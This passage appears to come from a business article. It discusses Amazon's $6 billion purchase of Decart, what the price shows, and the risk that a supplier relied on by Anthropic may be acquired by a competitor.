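Amazon's purchase shows that $6 billion was not an absurd price, since Amazon already knew the software well. It also shows that a supplier may not stay independent, which is a risk of preferring a contract to an acquisition. One of Bloomberg's sources said that Anthropic and Decart might still work together, but eleven weeks later Decart's founders had agreed to spend the next five years at Amazon.
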